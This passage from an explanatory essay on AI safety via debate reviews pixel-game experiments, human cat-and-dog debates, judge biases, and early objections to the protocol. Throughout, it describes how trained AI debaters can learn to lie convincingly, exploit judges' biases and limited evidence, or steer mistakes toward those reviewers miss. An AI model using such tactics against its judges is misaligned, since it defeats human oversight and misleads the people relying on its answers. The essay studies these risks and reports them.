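A debater trained only to win would therefore learn to lie about that image. If both debaters named the correct digit, either one could gain by switching to the successful lie. More training would make this worse, because the debaters would get better at finding the lie. If we defined the correct answer as the one that wins under optimal play, the correct answer for this image of a 5 would be 8.

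The liar wins 9.6% of games when it moves first and 12.6% when it moves second. If play were perfect, a liar who could win by moving first could also win by moving second. So lying would be the better strategy on about 9.6% of images, and the debater who moved second would win on another 3%. Some of the liar's wins may also come from mistakes by the honest debater, since even 10,000 continuations cover only a small part of the game.

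In debates, the judge is especially easy to convince that a digit is an 8 or a 9. The easiest lies are that a 5 is an 8 and that a 4 is a 9. When the judge sees random pixels instead, its mistakes have no obvious pattern.

Irving and colleagues think a liar can pass off a 5 as an 8 probably because debaters can reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, so nearly every white pixel in a 5 is consistent with an 8. The 5 differs mainly in having a gap at the lower left, where an 8 would have a stroke. The honest debater could win by showing that this spot is black, but the rules don't allow it. So the liar's success here probably reflects the game's limits on evidence more than any difficulty in refuting lies.

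In a natural-language debate, Alice could say that the spot is black and challenge Bob to show otherwise. The pixel game has no such statements, and it guarantees that every piece of evidence is genuine. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises this issue. It calls the digit results promising but asks whether the central claim holds for statements that are harder to check.

### Does the opponent make the difference?

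Debate beats random pixels, but a single debater who names a digit and reveals the pixels that best support it might beat them too. Researchers call this consultancy. If it works as well as debate, the improvement comes from having someone choose the pixels, not from the argument between two sides. The 2018 experiment didn't test consultancy.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them.

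Their debate differs from the 2018 game. One debater names what the picture shows, and its opponent names nothing and only tries to reduce the judge's confidence in that answer. The experimenters calculated the best play exactly, against a judge trained on random cells. They then measured how often the first debater's answer was correct:

| Images | Judge with four random cells | One adviser, no opponent | Debate, four turns | Judge averaged over every choice of four cells | Network that sees the whole image |
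|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 90.5% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% | 70.9% |

On digits, the adviser gives the correct answer 90.4% of the time even without an opponent. Its only aim is to convince the judge, but the correct digit is usually the one it can make most convincing. Most of the improvement over revealing random cells therefore doesn't require an opponent.

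Debate is better than the adviser on all three datasets, but the simpler method in the fifth column does about as well. The judge considers all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and averages its opinions, so nobody chooses any cells. A judge shown one random set is often wrong because that set is uninformative, and averaging removes this bad luck. Debate beats averaging by less than two points on digits, barely matches it on clothing, and does slightly worse on photographs.

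Much of the opponent's role here is to keep the first debater from cheating. With 58,905 sets of cells to choose from, a lone adviser can find an unusual one that makes the judge sure of a wrong answer. An opponent who picks half of the cells can usually prevent this. The effect is largest on a version of the clothing pictures that the experimenters altered to remove the simplest statistical differences between kinds of garment. There, the lone adviser was right 50.6% of the time, compared with 73.6% for debate and 72.5% for averaging.

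The experimenters also varied how hard the adviser tried, by having it pick at random from its best options instead of always taking the best. The harder it tried, the less often its answer was correct, on all six versions of the images. Debate at full strength stayed close to the accuracy of averaging. This supports debate as protection against a judge's weak spots, which is part of what Irving and colleagues wanted. It's weaker evidence for their larger hope that debaters can help a judge reach answers far beyond its own ability.

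Averaging wouldn't help with most real questions. Someone who wants to know whether a 300-page book contains a malicious argument won't learn much from reading four random lines, however many times they do it. The experimenters make a similar point about books, so they don't conclude that debate is useless elsewhere.

*An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* reports similar results on digits with a similar set-up, about 95% for debate and about 90% for the single adviser. It also argues that the 2018 digit experiment doesn't match the theory very well, because both debaters name an answer at the start. In the prime-counting example, Alice gives an answer and Bob only looks for a flaw in it.

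### A judge that learns how the game works

The judge in the 2018 experiment treats every pixel as randomly chosen, though a sensible human judge would know that two opponents had picked them. The later experimenters therefore trained some judges on the cells that debaters actually selected, and gave those judges the first debater's answer.

With these judges, the advantage of debate disappeared. On digits, the lone adviser was right 94.4% of the time and the best version of debate about 94.1%. On the altered clothing pictures, one version of debate scored 76.2% and the adviser 75.5%. Debate usually did worse when the debaters took turns revealing one cell than when each revealed two at once, and the experimenters had no clear explanation.

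These judges learned mostly to believe whatever the first debater claimed. This works because they can still catch some lies, and the risk of being caught keeps the debater's claims mostly true. The experimenters could train judges this way only because they had the correct labels.

They also found a version of a problem that Wei Dai raised, which is that two debaters who give the same answer may have nothing left to argue about. Under one set of rules, the opponent had to name a digit immediately after the first debater. When the first debater's digit was correct, the opponent often did best by naming it too. Their scores then cancelled out no matter which cells they revealed, so neither had any reason to reveal a useful one.

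As a result, a judge that saw only the cells was right 58.4% of the time, even though the first debater's answer was right 93.8% of the time. The experimenters fixed this by having the opponent name its digit after the judge had seen all the cells.

The debaters can only point, so they don't make arguments in the usual sense. The experimenters tried giving them a tiny language, in which each debater could attach a 0 or a 1 to every cell it revealed and the judge could learn what the symbols meant. The debaters mainly used the symbols to repeat the answer that the judge already knew, and accuracy hardly changed. With photographs, for example, accuracy in two-turn debates was 45.7% with the symbols and 46.0% without them.

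The experimenters suggest a reason to expect arguments to help little in these games. A judge with unlimited computing power could work out from the evidence what each side would argue, so arguments help a judge who has the evidence but can't think it through. The pixel games use debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who reason better. They therefore mostly test judges who lack evidence, and may miss the main benefit of debate. Another possible explanation is that the judges were too small to learn a useful language.

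Kovařík and Carey mention 2019 work by Kovařík that used debate in the digit game to train an image classifier, instead of keeping the judge fixed.

### Cats and dogs

In the 2018 proposal's second game, people play all three roles and can talk. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them, chosen at random, must lie. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each can also reveal one pixel per debate, which is guaranteed to be genuine. Irving and colleagues built a website for the game and suggested a similar one with a hidden Wikipedia page, in which each debater can reveal one word.

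The threat of revealing a single pixel can keep a debater honest about many claims. Suppose Alice describes the colours of 50 pixels and one description is false. Bob can see the photograph, so he can reveal that pixel and win. If he reveals nothing, he in effect admits that all 50 descriptions are correct. Alice can therefore describe as much of the picture as the judge has time to hear, and neither side may need to reveal its pixel until the end.

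Irving and colleagues expect a debate like the one about the cat's green eye to narrow until the two sides disagree about a single pixel and the liar has run out of explanations. Alice then reveals that pixel and wins.

"AI safety via debate" reports that it is "extremely difficult to lie" if the debaters know how to play, and that the honest debater usually wins. This is the authors' impression from informal games among colleagues. The paper doesn't give the number of games, the win rate or how the players were chosen, and it leaves formal experiments to future work. It also has no comparison with a single debater, so we don't know how often a judge would have identified the animal from one person's description.

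### Vaniver's games

The most detailed account of play comes from Vaniver, a LessWrong writer who played several times and won often. According to Shah (2018) in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, Vaniver had become more optimistic about debate but worried that it worked because the examples were so simple. Shah found it hard to see how a debate picks out one path through all the possible arguments, and thought concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped.

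Vaniver agreed that the honest side has an advantage when everyone talks quickly. An honest debater can point to the eyes, nose and paws immediately, while a liar has to check whether each false statement might be exposed and whether each true one might give away the animal. The liar could invent a complete fake photograph before starting, but rarely has time. To make the contest fairer, Vaniver suggested giving the liar software that finds or creates a similar picture of the other animal.

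Revealing a single pixel worked best for settling disputes about the shape of the pupils. A cat's pupils are often vertical slits, and a dog's are round. If the honest debater draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the liar draws a square one, some pixel must be inside one box and outside the other, and revealing it shows who is right. This doesn't work on a cat whose pupils are wide open.

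Whiskers were much harder, even though they are good evidence of a cat. A whisker is a thin, light line, and one light pixel could equally be white fur or a reflection on dark fur. To describe the line, the debater would need many small rectangles or a long list of pixels, which the judge would have to assemble into a picture.

Colour caused problems too. In one game, a player revealed a dark grey pixel, about 64 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and said that it was part of a pupil. A pupil is usually darker, but the player had lied only about what the pixel was, not about its colour. The opponent had to reveal a neighbouring pixel, at about 8, to show where the pupil really was.

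A liar can also call a light grey pixel "medium grey". The opponent may not want to use its only pixel to expose such a small lie, especially if a bigger one might follow. A judge who sees only that pixel may also be unable to tell which word fits. Vaniver added that lying about contrast is safer than lying about a single pixel, because one pixel can't show a contrast.

He once argued honestly for a tortoiseshell cat and won the point by explaining that dogs can't have that colouring. He worried that a judge who didn't know this would have to take his word for it, and that he could just as confidently make up similar facts that no pixel could disprove. In another game, he was the judge and the two debaters agreed on a colouring that only dogs have. He thought the one arguing for a cat probably didn't know this, or they would have disputed the colours.

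The hardest disputes were about what a pixel showed. If the photograph is of a black cat, a liar can claim that a dark patch on its chest is the nose of a chocolate Labrador. Both sides agree that the pixel is dark, so revealing it doesn't settle the dispute. Vaniver thought the honest debater might still win by returning to the pupils, but the liar could make five arguments for a dog while the honest debater could disprove only one.

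### Wei Dai's replies

In the comments, Wei Dai defended the game. He quoted the rule that declining to reveal a pixel amounts to admitting the claim, so the one-pixel limit is less strict than it looks. He also thought debaters should state exact colour values instead of using words like "medium grey", because AI debaters would have no good reason to talk about subjective impressions and the judge could rule against any that did.

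Stating exact pixel values helps answer an objection from Vaniver. He imagined a liar who alters the photograph very slightly everywhere, just enough to make it look like the other animal, and then describes the altered version. No single pixel would be very wrong. But if the liar says that a pixel's value is 120 and it's really 126, revealing the pixel proves the statement false. For this to work, the judge must treat any false value as decisive. Wei Dai added that the evidence needn't be conclusive in every debate. If giving many exact values makes honesty win more often than lying, training should move the debaters towards honesty.

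Vaniver replied that debaters have a legitimate reason to speak loosely, since it saves time. If both sides read out the value of every pixel, the honest debater would certainly win, because each could test one value from the other's list. But the judge would have to listen to every value, and debate is supposed to spare the judge that work. For questions harder than telling cats from dogs, the judge might not understand the raw data.

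Wei Dai accepted that disputes over interpretation are harder. He thought the judge needed enough knowledge of the subject to follow them. Sometimes the honest debater could supply that knowledge, for example by pointing to a section of a textbook, but Dai didn't know what to do when that wasn't possible.

Vaniver also described a game played in his office with a drawing that could be either a cat or a dog. It had large round pupils, like a dog's, but a pink triangular nose and pointed ears, more like a cat's. One debater thought it was a cat and the other thought it was a dog. Both mistakenly believed they had been told to lie, so each argued for the animal they thought it wasn't.

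Neither debater would have needed to misdescribe a pixel to make a case, and revealing one would not have settled the question. Vaniver thinks this is closer to the situations where people would want debate, such as when an AI system is itself unsure whether a new drug does more good than harm. Wei Dai replied that debaters in such cases are supposed to state and defend probabilities, but he complained that the 2018 paper gives little idea of what that debate would look like.

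Judges in the cat-and-dog debates also have no stake in the answer. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs but doubt that it works for moral questions, where the judge may start with a strong and mistaken feeling. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that some problems with people may appear only in realistic discussions about values, which is a reason to have people stand in for AI debaters now instead of waiting for better machines. Irving and colleagues suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are often biased, then measuring whether the bias shrinks as the debate goes from one step to two or three.

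## Whether a human judge is good enough

The judge in the cat-and-dog game only needs to know what cats and dogs look like. For harder subjects, Irving and colleagues think there is a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and below which lies can win. They infer this from the theorem about PSPACE, but that theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, so it doesn't show whether real people are above the threshold.

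The two-move game shows how sharp such a threshold could be. Alice should lie if Bob's reply exposing the lie succeeds less than 40% of the time. If one judge accepts that reply 41% of the time and another accepts it 39% of the time, a perfectly trained Alice would always tell the truth to the first and always lie to the second.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell, describes debate as an amplifier. If a judge has a bias but drops it once somebody points it out, debate can remove the bias. If the judge welcomes anything that supports the bias, debaters will learn to supply it, and the verdicts may become more biased than the judge's unaided opinion. Irving and Askell call the idea of a threshold between judges who are good enough and those who are not "only intuition". Many judges could fall somewhere in between, or the threshold could vary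 so much between questions that even strong judges are too weak for many of them.

If the judge is too weak for a question, the debaters might admit that they can't settle it, or one of them might mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues consider the first outcome fine and the second potentially disastrous.

### Belief bias

Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. They are concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* illustrates this with two arguments like these:

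| Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|
| No addictive things are cheap. | No cigarettes are cheap. |
| Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are cheap. |
| So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

The two arguments have the same invalid form, but people often accept the first and usually reject the second. To see what's wrong with the first, imagine a world where the only addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and cheap cigarettes are harmless. Both premises are true there, but the conclusion is false.

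Arguments like these, with two premises and a conclusion, are called syllogisms. In a 1983 experiment described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Evans and colleagues asked people whether syllogisms were valid. When an invalid syllogism had a believable conclusion, people called it valid about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

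*Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* gave people six syllogisms and told them to consider only the information in front of them. They were right 99% of the time when belief and logic agreed and 55% when the two conflicted, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier study found 97% and 43%.

In a debate, Bob would point out the flaw, but nobody did so in these experiments. Whether he could overcome the bias may depend on its cause, which psychologists dispute. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes one theory, that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and think harder about unbelievable ones. If that theory is right, Bob could help by describing the world of expensive cigarettes. But the judge might also look harder for faults in Bob's objection than in Alice's claim, because Bob's conclusion is unwelcome.

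Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested something closer to a debate. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was right most of the time. When the experimenters asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

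People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved. The arguments did make people less inclined to follow the model, and more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Each side made only one statement and never replied to the other, so this is a weak test of debate, but it shows that reading one argument from each side isn't enough to make people more accurate than the system they are checking.

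### Finding better judges

Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies, starting with a majority vote. If judges make independent mistakes and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so voting makes a widely shared bias worse. If nine in ten people accept the bad argument about cigarettes, a panel of five would reject it less than 1% of the time.

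Another remedy is to give more weight to better judges. Irving and colleagues cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who would resist belief bias. Recchia and colleagues found that judging accuracy correlated only weakly with scores on reasoning tests, at 0.25 for numeracy and 0.15 for syllogisms. These scores accounted for about 6% and 2% of the variation in accuracy between people. Since each person judged only four questions, luck may have hidden some of the real connection.

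Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", similar to the superforecasters identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the improvement was still measurable a year or two later. Researchers can eventually check a forecast against events, but developers can test judges only on questions with known answers, and would have to hope that the skill carries over to questions without them.

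The instructions judges receive and the conditions they work under may also affect their judgment. According to Irving and colleagues, asking people what is known, instead of what they believe, can raise their scores on science tests. Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens belief bias, and in one study strong negative emotions reduced it. Trained debaters would probably learn to influence the bias, which helps only if it's easier to weaken than to strengthen. If the bias can't be overcome for some kinds of question, it may be enough to know which kinds they are and not rely on debate for them.

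### Checking a step without knowing the words

A judge may also be unbiased but not understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands almost none of this, so the debate continues until the disagreement is about one small step, such as this one from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

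1. The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor.

Alice accepts the first three statements and says the fourth is false. The judge can see that she's wrong without knowing what a functor is, because the argument has the same form as this one: the mayor is the eldest child of the town's founder, the town had only one founder, and a person has only one eldest child, so there is only one mayor. Alice also can't go back and reject the earlier statements one by one, since she has already said where the first mistake is.

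This works only if each word keeps its meaning. The argument "The money is in the bank, and the bank floods every spring, so the money gets wet" uses "bank" in two senses. Anyone who knows both senses sees the trick, but a judge who doesn't know the word would find the argument as good as the one about the mayor. The functor example has a similar problem. When mathematicians say that there is only one left adjoint, they count interchangeable ones as the same. A debater could use this loose sense in one step and the strict sense in another.

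Buhl and colleagues worry about a version of this in which a debater defines a term differently in different branches of an argument. A judge who sees only the last step of one branch can't catch it. Cross-examination should expose the inconsistency by letting one debater question a copy of the other saved from earlier in the debate, but the protocol in their plan doesn't include cross-examination.

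The method also fails for concepts that have no mechanical rules. A chess master may call a position "cramped", and no list of statements about the word would let a beginner check whether the master is right. Irving and colleagues note that people reason with such concepts all the time. A debater may also need a way of reasoning that is new to the judge, as probability once was to everyone. The debater would first have to convince the judge that it is sound.

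Irving and colleagues expect their example to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains unfamiliar words. Research on belief bias is relevant because psychologists often put an invented word in the middle of a syllogism. In an example from *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, no ice creams are vons, and some vons are hot, so some ice creams are not hot. The conclusion doesn't follow, but people accept arguments like this more readily than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Not knowing what a von is doesn't protect them, because they already believe the conclusion about ice cream. A judge has no opinions about functors, which may make an argument's logical form easier to see. The riskier debates would be those that use technical terms to reach a conclusion the judge already wants to believe.

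A judge who can check every step may still misjudge a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements and a person who can follow only three at a time. In theory this is enough, provided that each statement repeats whatever the later ones need. In a ledger, for example, each line gives the old balance, the payment and the new balance, so we can check line 80 without remembering line 5. Arguments in words rarely repeat everything that later statements need. If "safe" means one thing in statement 5 and another in statement 80, the judge won't notice unless the opposing debater does and quotes the two together. Irving and colleagues suspect that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

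### When both sides accept the facts

The functor debaters accept the same premises but disagree about what follows from them, and a rule of logic settles the question. Arithmetic can sometimes do the same. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about how quickly a quantum computer could solve a certain kind of logic problem. The liar described a fast method. The honest debater quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. The liar accepted this rule but denied that the method broke it.

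In quantum mechanics, each outcome has an amplitude, a number whose square is the outcome's probability, so the squares must add up to 1. Suppose two outcomes have amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.995. One step of the liar's method might move 0.01 from the second to the first, giving 0.11 and 0.985. Their squares add up to only 0.98, so the method breaks the rule. The honest debater made this argument in algebra, and everyone who judged the debate identified the liar. Irving and Askell offer the debate as an illustration, not as data.

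Other disputes can't end in a calculation. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles persuades it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. It still refuses, and he could keep adding premises forever. A debate has to end with a step that the judge sees is right without further argument, and belief bias makes people misjudge steps of this kind.

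Disputes about overlapping evidence are harder to settle. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that three studies found a medicine effective, and that any one of them alone would multiply the odds that it works by 4. Starting from even odds, three independent studies give 64 to 1, or about 98%. If all three studied the same patients, they might be worth little more than one study, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%. The debaters can agree about everything the researchers did and still disagree about how much the overlap matters. Splitting the evidence into pieces doesn't help, because the dispute is about how the pieces combine. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine overlapping evidence.

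### The call for social scientists

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges, and that most AI safety researchers didn't have the background to run them. They asked for help from psychologists, economists, political scientists and others who study how people think. In the experiments they proposed, people would play the debaters as well as the judge.

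*AI safety via debate* asks how well untrained people judge debates, and whether anyone can pick out the good judges without an answer key. It also asks whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, whether training or teamwork improves it, and which questions and styles of debate are easiest to judge.

Such experiments are hard to design. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and the liar shouldn't give themselves away by hesitating. The liar must also be good at lying, and domain experts may not be, because they may have spent their careers only trying to tell the truth.

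OpenAI announced in 2019 that it was hiring full-time social scientists to work on this research. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people that year, and other groups have since measured how often judges of text debates choose the right answer. Some researchers have moved into the field. One is Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team, whose *Scalable Oversight* (2024) describes using AI to assist human raters.

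Many of the questions Irving and Askell raised in 2019 are still open. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* draws on their work for a list of problems, including whether to pool several people's judgments, let them discuss a question first, or give more weight to confident judges. The last idea works only if confident judges tend to be more accurate. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

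### Assuming that people are right often enough

Buhl and colleagues make "good human input" one of the main assumptions in their argument that a system trained by debate would be safe. This means that human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts to establish, even though they restrict their system to AI research and leave out questions that involve value judgments.

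Developers could run trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but judges might do worse in subjects where nobody can check the answers. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the rate of systematic error has to be. They suggest giving judges better tools and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong.

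Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, turns the last idea into a rule. Suppose people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but we don't know which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overrule the human answer on any questions he chooses, up to 1% of the total. Bob can defeat a case that depends on a single human judgment by overruling it, so Alice needs enough separate lines of argument that he can't block them all. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice wins only when her argument would survive any pattern of human errors within the limit.

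Irving points out that the rule depends on what the 1% is a percentage of. Suppose people are wrong about 10,000 of a million everyday questions. Trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, and if every debate ended on one of those 10,000, the judge would always be wrong. Developers could instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters reach. They can observe these questions, but would still have to assume that people usually answer them correctly. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that assumption, arguing that training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

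Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. He also suspected that Bob would have too much power. In a debate about whether one particular bridge is safe, all the questions about that bridge are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every one of them and Alice could never win.

Irving replied to the first point that, for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers to compare against. Or developers could raise the limit until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the limit by how much error the system can tolerate and still be useful, rather than by how often people are wrong.

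## Early objections to the rules and incentives of the game

The rules of the game might reward the wrong behaviour even with a careful judge. Readers raised several objections of this kind soon after Irving and colleagues published the proposal, and the paper includes others.

### Committing to an answer too early

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, objected to the rule that debaters must keep their opening answers. In the vacation debate, Bob's suggestion of Bali might make Alice realise that Hawaii would be better than either Bali or Alaska. If she says so, she loses and Bali wins. Worley considered this a loss for both sides, because one of them has found a better answer that can't win. He preferred a single agent that argues for and against an answer, uses both sets of arguments to work out a new one, and then repeats the process.

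Irving and colleagues expect the improvement that Worley wanted within a debate to happen over many debates, through training. Suppose the traveller would rate Alaska 5 out of 10, Bali 7 and Hawaii 9. Alice opens with Alaska and loses to Bali. After enough losses she tries Bali, which loses to Hawaii, and eventually she opens with Hawaii, which nothing beats.

This works only if Alice could have thought of Hawaii before Bob said anything. The same network plays both sides, so she can in principle predict what Bob will suggest, but she then has to run the whole debate in her head before giving her opening answer. Language models can now do some of this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, both debaters reason privately before writing the text that the judge and the opponent see. Alice could consider Alaska, think of Bali, and settle on Hawaii before answering.

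Worley's objection is stronger when the debaters are people, who get no such training. Barnes and Christiano relaxed the rule in their experiments. If a debater's answer under cross-examination surprised the opponent, the opponent could go back to where the disputed term first came up and change their own answers from there. This relied on good faith, because a debater who kept claiming to be surprised could make the debate impractically long.

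Irving and colleagues also considered using a new pair of debaters at each step, with the judge scoring each pair separately. A later debater would then have no reason to defend an earlier one's mistake. But the judge would have to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good, which may be much harder than deciding who won.

### Answers that take a long time to justify

In an online discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, Wei Dai pointed out that its PSPACE theorem lets statements grow with the length of the question and answer, while its safety argument keeps them short. With short statements, a debate about a novel or a large program could need an impractical number of turns. If developers also limit the number of turns, debaters will favour answers they can defend briefly.

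His example was software, where explaining why a program has a good design can take a long time, but one measurement shows that it's fast. Suppose Alice's program runs in two seconds but takes a week to change, while Bob's runs in three seconds and takes an hour to change. Alice needs one statement to show that hers is faster. If Bob needs twenty statements to show that his is easier to change, and the rules allow him five, Alice wins. Debaters trained this way would learn to write fast programs that are hard to change.

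Irving accepted the point about length. He said this could also be called a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of", and that it was unclear which description was more accurate. He thought the important question was whether short debates would produce misleading answers or only less precise ones, such as "I don't know."

In the software example, the short debate misleads the judge. The judge is right to be confident that Alice's program is faster, but the customer asked for a good program. Bob could try arguing that five statements aren't enough to compare the designs. But he would first have to convince the judge that the design matters more than one second of running time, which might also take more than five statements.

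Some questions need long debates however good the debaters are. Irving and colleagues give the example of averaging a large set of numbers. If Alice misstates the average of a million customer ratings, Bob has to follow the error through about 20 halvings to reach a single rating that the judge can check. The judge also has to understand which ratings belong to each half, and the debaters must be able to calculate the average of any group they discuss.

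The Google DeepMind researchers limited the length of criticisms but not of solutions, which might create a different bias. Alice would risk less with a mistake that takes 400 words to explain than with one that takes 40. But Bob can look for mistakes privately for as long as he likes, so the limit affects only what he can explain to the judge.

### Conclusions that rest on many weak reasons

The 2018 proposal deals with weak evidence by having debaters state how confident they are in each point. Wei Dai thought this would still put an honest debater, Alice, at a disadvantage. Nobody has time to work out every probability exactly, so she will sometimes state too much confidence and sometimes too little. Her opponent, Bob, can ignore half of her points, spend twice as long on each of the others, and attack the one she overstated most.

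Suppose Alice supports her conclusion with ten claims, and her confidence in each is typically off by 5 percentage points, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they mostly cancel out, leaving her average confidence typically off by only about 1.6 points. But the most overstated of the ten claims will on average be nearly 8 points too high. Adding more claims makes her overall case more accurate, but it also tends to give Bob a more overstated claim to attack. A debater who relies on one claim doesn't have this weakness, because a single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

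Wei Dai suggested that Alice could defend herself by showing that she had reasoned as well as her time allowed. The judge would then need to know what good reasoning under a time limit looks like, or Alice would have to teach the judge, which is also hard. Christiano was "relatively optimistic" that some mechanism could stop this kind of selective criticism. He also suggested training a model to predict how a debate about each of the ten claims would turn out, so the judge wouldn't have to rely on the one Bob picked.

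The scoring rule that Barnes and Christiano introduced two years later helps with this, although they designed it to stop debaters from exaggerating. A debater who claims 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% loses about 0.09 points per question on average, and smaller errors lose much less. If Alice says 80% when the best estimate is 75%, and Bob says 75%, he gains only about 0.007 points on average. He can still pick her worst estimate, but she no longer loses the whole debate because of it.

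Barnes and Christiano also deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to discuss next. They added the deduction because a dishonest debater could otherwise keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. It would also discourage trivial criticism. With a deduction of 0.01, a debater would lose points by correcting a probability from 80% to 75% but would still gain by correcting one from 99.99% to 98%.

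Two of their other changes deal with how claims fit together. The first allows for claims that depend on each other. Suppose a dishonest Alice argues that the gardener committed a burglary, and her case requires him to have been both in the kitchen and at the front gate at noon. Bob knows that the gardener can't have been in both places, but not which claim is false. If Bob gives each claim a 50% chance, there appears to be a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano let him say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true and that the second has no chance if the first is true.

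The second change deals with true claims that mislead when combined. A car dealer might truthfully say that a car has had one owner, has new tyres and passed its last inspection, while leaving out that the engine failed yesterday. If debaters can only dispute individual claims, the honest debater has nothing to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can choose to argue about that question.

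In theory, these changes answer much of Wei Dai's objection, but they don't include a method for the judge to settle disputes about how much two pieces of evidence overlap. The mathematics problems Google DeepMind used are also a poor test, because solving them seldom depends on adding up weak evidence. The researchers say the most important open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers automatically.

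### Why people don't already do this

Wei Dai also asked why people don't already use debate if it is so good at finding the truth. For example, he asked why nobody had held a debate between two suppliers to help a company choose between them, and, if such a debate wouldn't help, what makes AI systems different from people.

Irving answered that people often do use adversarial debate. He thought AI researchers could design better debates, because the people who benefit from existing rules usually write them, as lawyers do for legal debates and tenured professors do for academic ones.

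Christiano agreed that much of what people do already looks like debate, and he expected suppliers to criticise each other's pitches. He thought people could probably hold much better debates, but that designing them would be hard and the gains modest. Institutions have their own problems, and whoever pays to develop a better method gets only a little of the benefit.

He added that people can't share activations as AI debaters might, and that differences in intelligence or charm between two human suppliers may matter more than which of them is honest.

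Wei Dai replied that suppliers usually don't see each other's pitches, and that letting them do so might help them agree to raise prices. The game between suppliers isn't zero-sum, because both would gain from higher prices at the customer's expense. He also noticed that human debaters don't confine themselves to one line of argument. He explained that in AI training the judge's time is very expensive compared with the debaters', so it makes sense to have the judge follow only one path.

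The argument that honesty wins is also about players who have practised until neither can improve by changing strategy. Two suppliers who pitch to the same company once a year are nowhere near that point, so their debates are little guide to how well-trained machines would play. For the same reason, the success or failure of courts and debating societies is weak evidence about the proposal.

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's update gave a more pessimistic explanation. He argued that most serious disagreements are between worldviews, and that people build their worldviews to be nearly free of contradictions. For example, an atheist might tell a Christian that God can't explain the complexity of life, because God would have to be even more complex. The Christian replies that God is perfectly simple and that simple things are more powerful than complex ones. This reply, he said, belongs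 to a consistent philosophy that goes back to Plato, so no single step exposes a mistake. Another commenter replied that the Christian could make the same complaint about the atheist, since every argument rests on something unproven.

AI debaters only have to convince the judge, so they don't need to agree with each other about the steps of an argument. But if the judge shares one side's worldview, that side has an advantage whether or not it is right.

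### Training a system to be convincing

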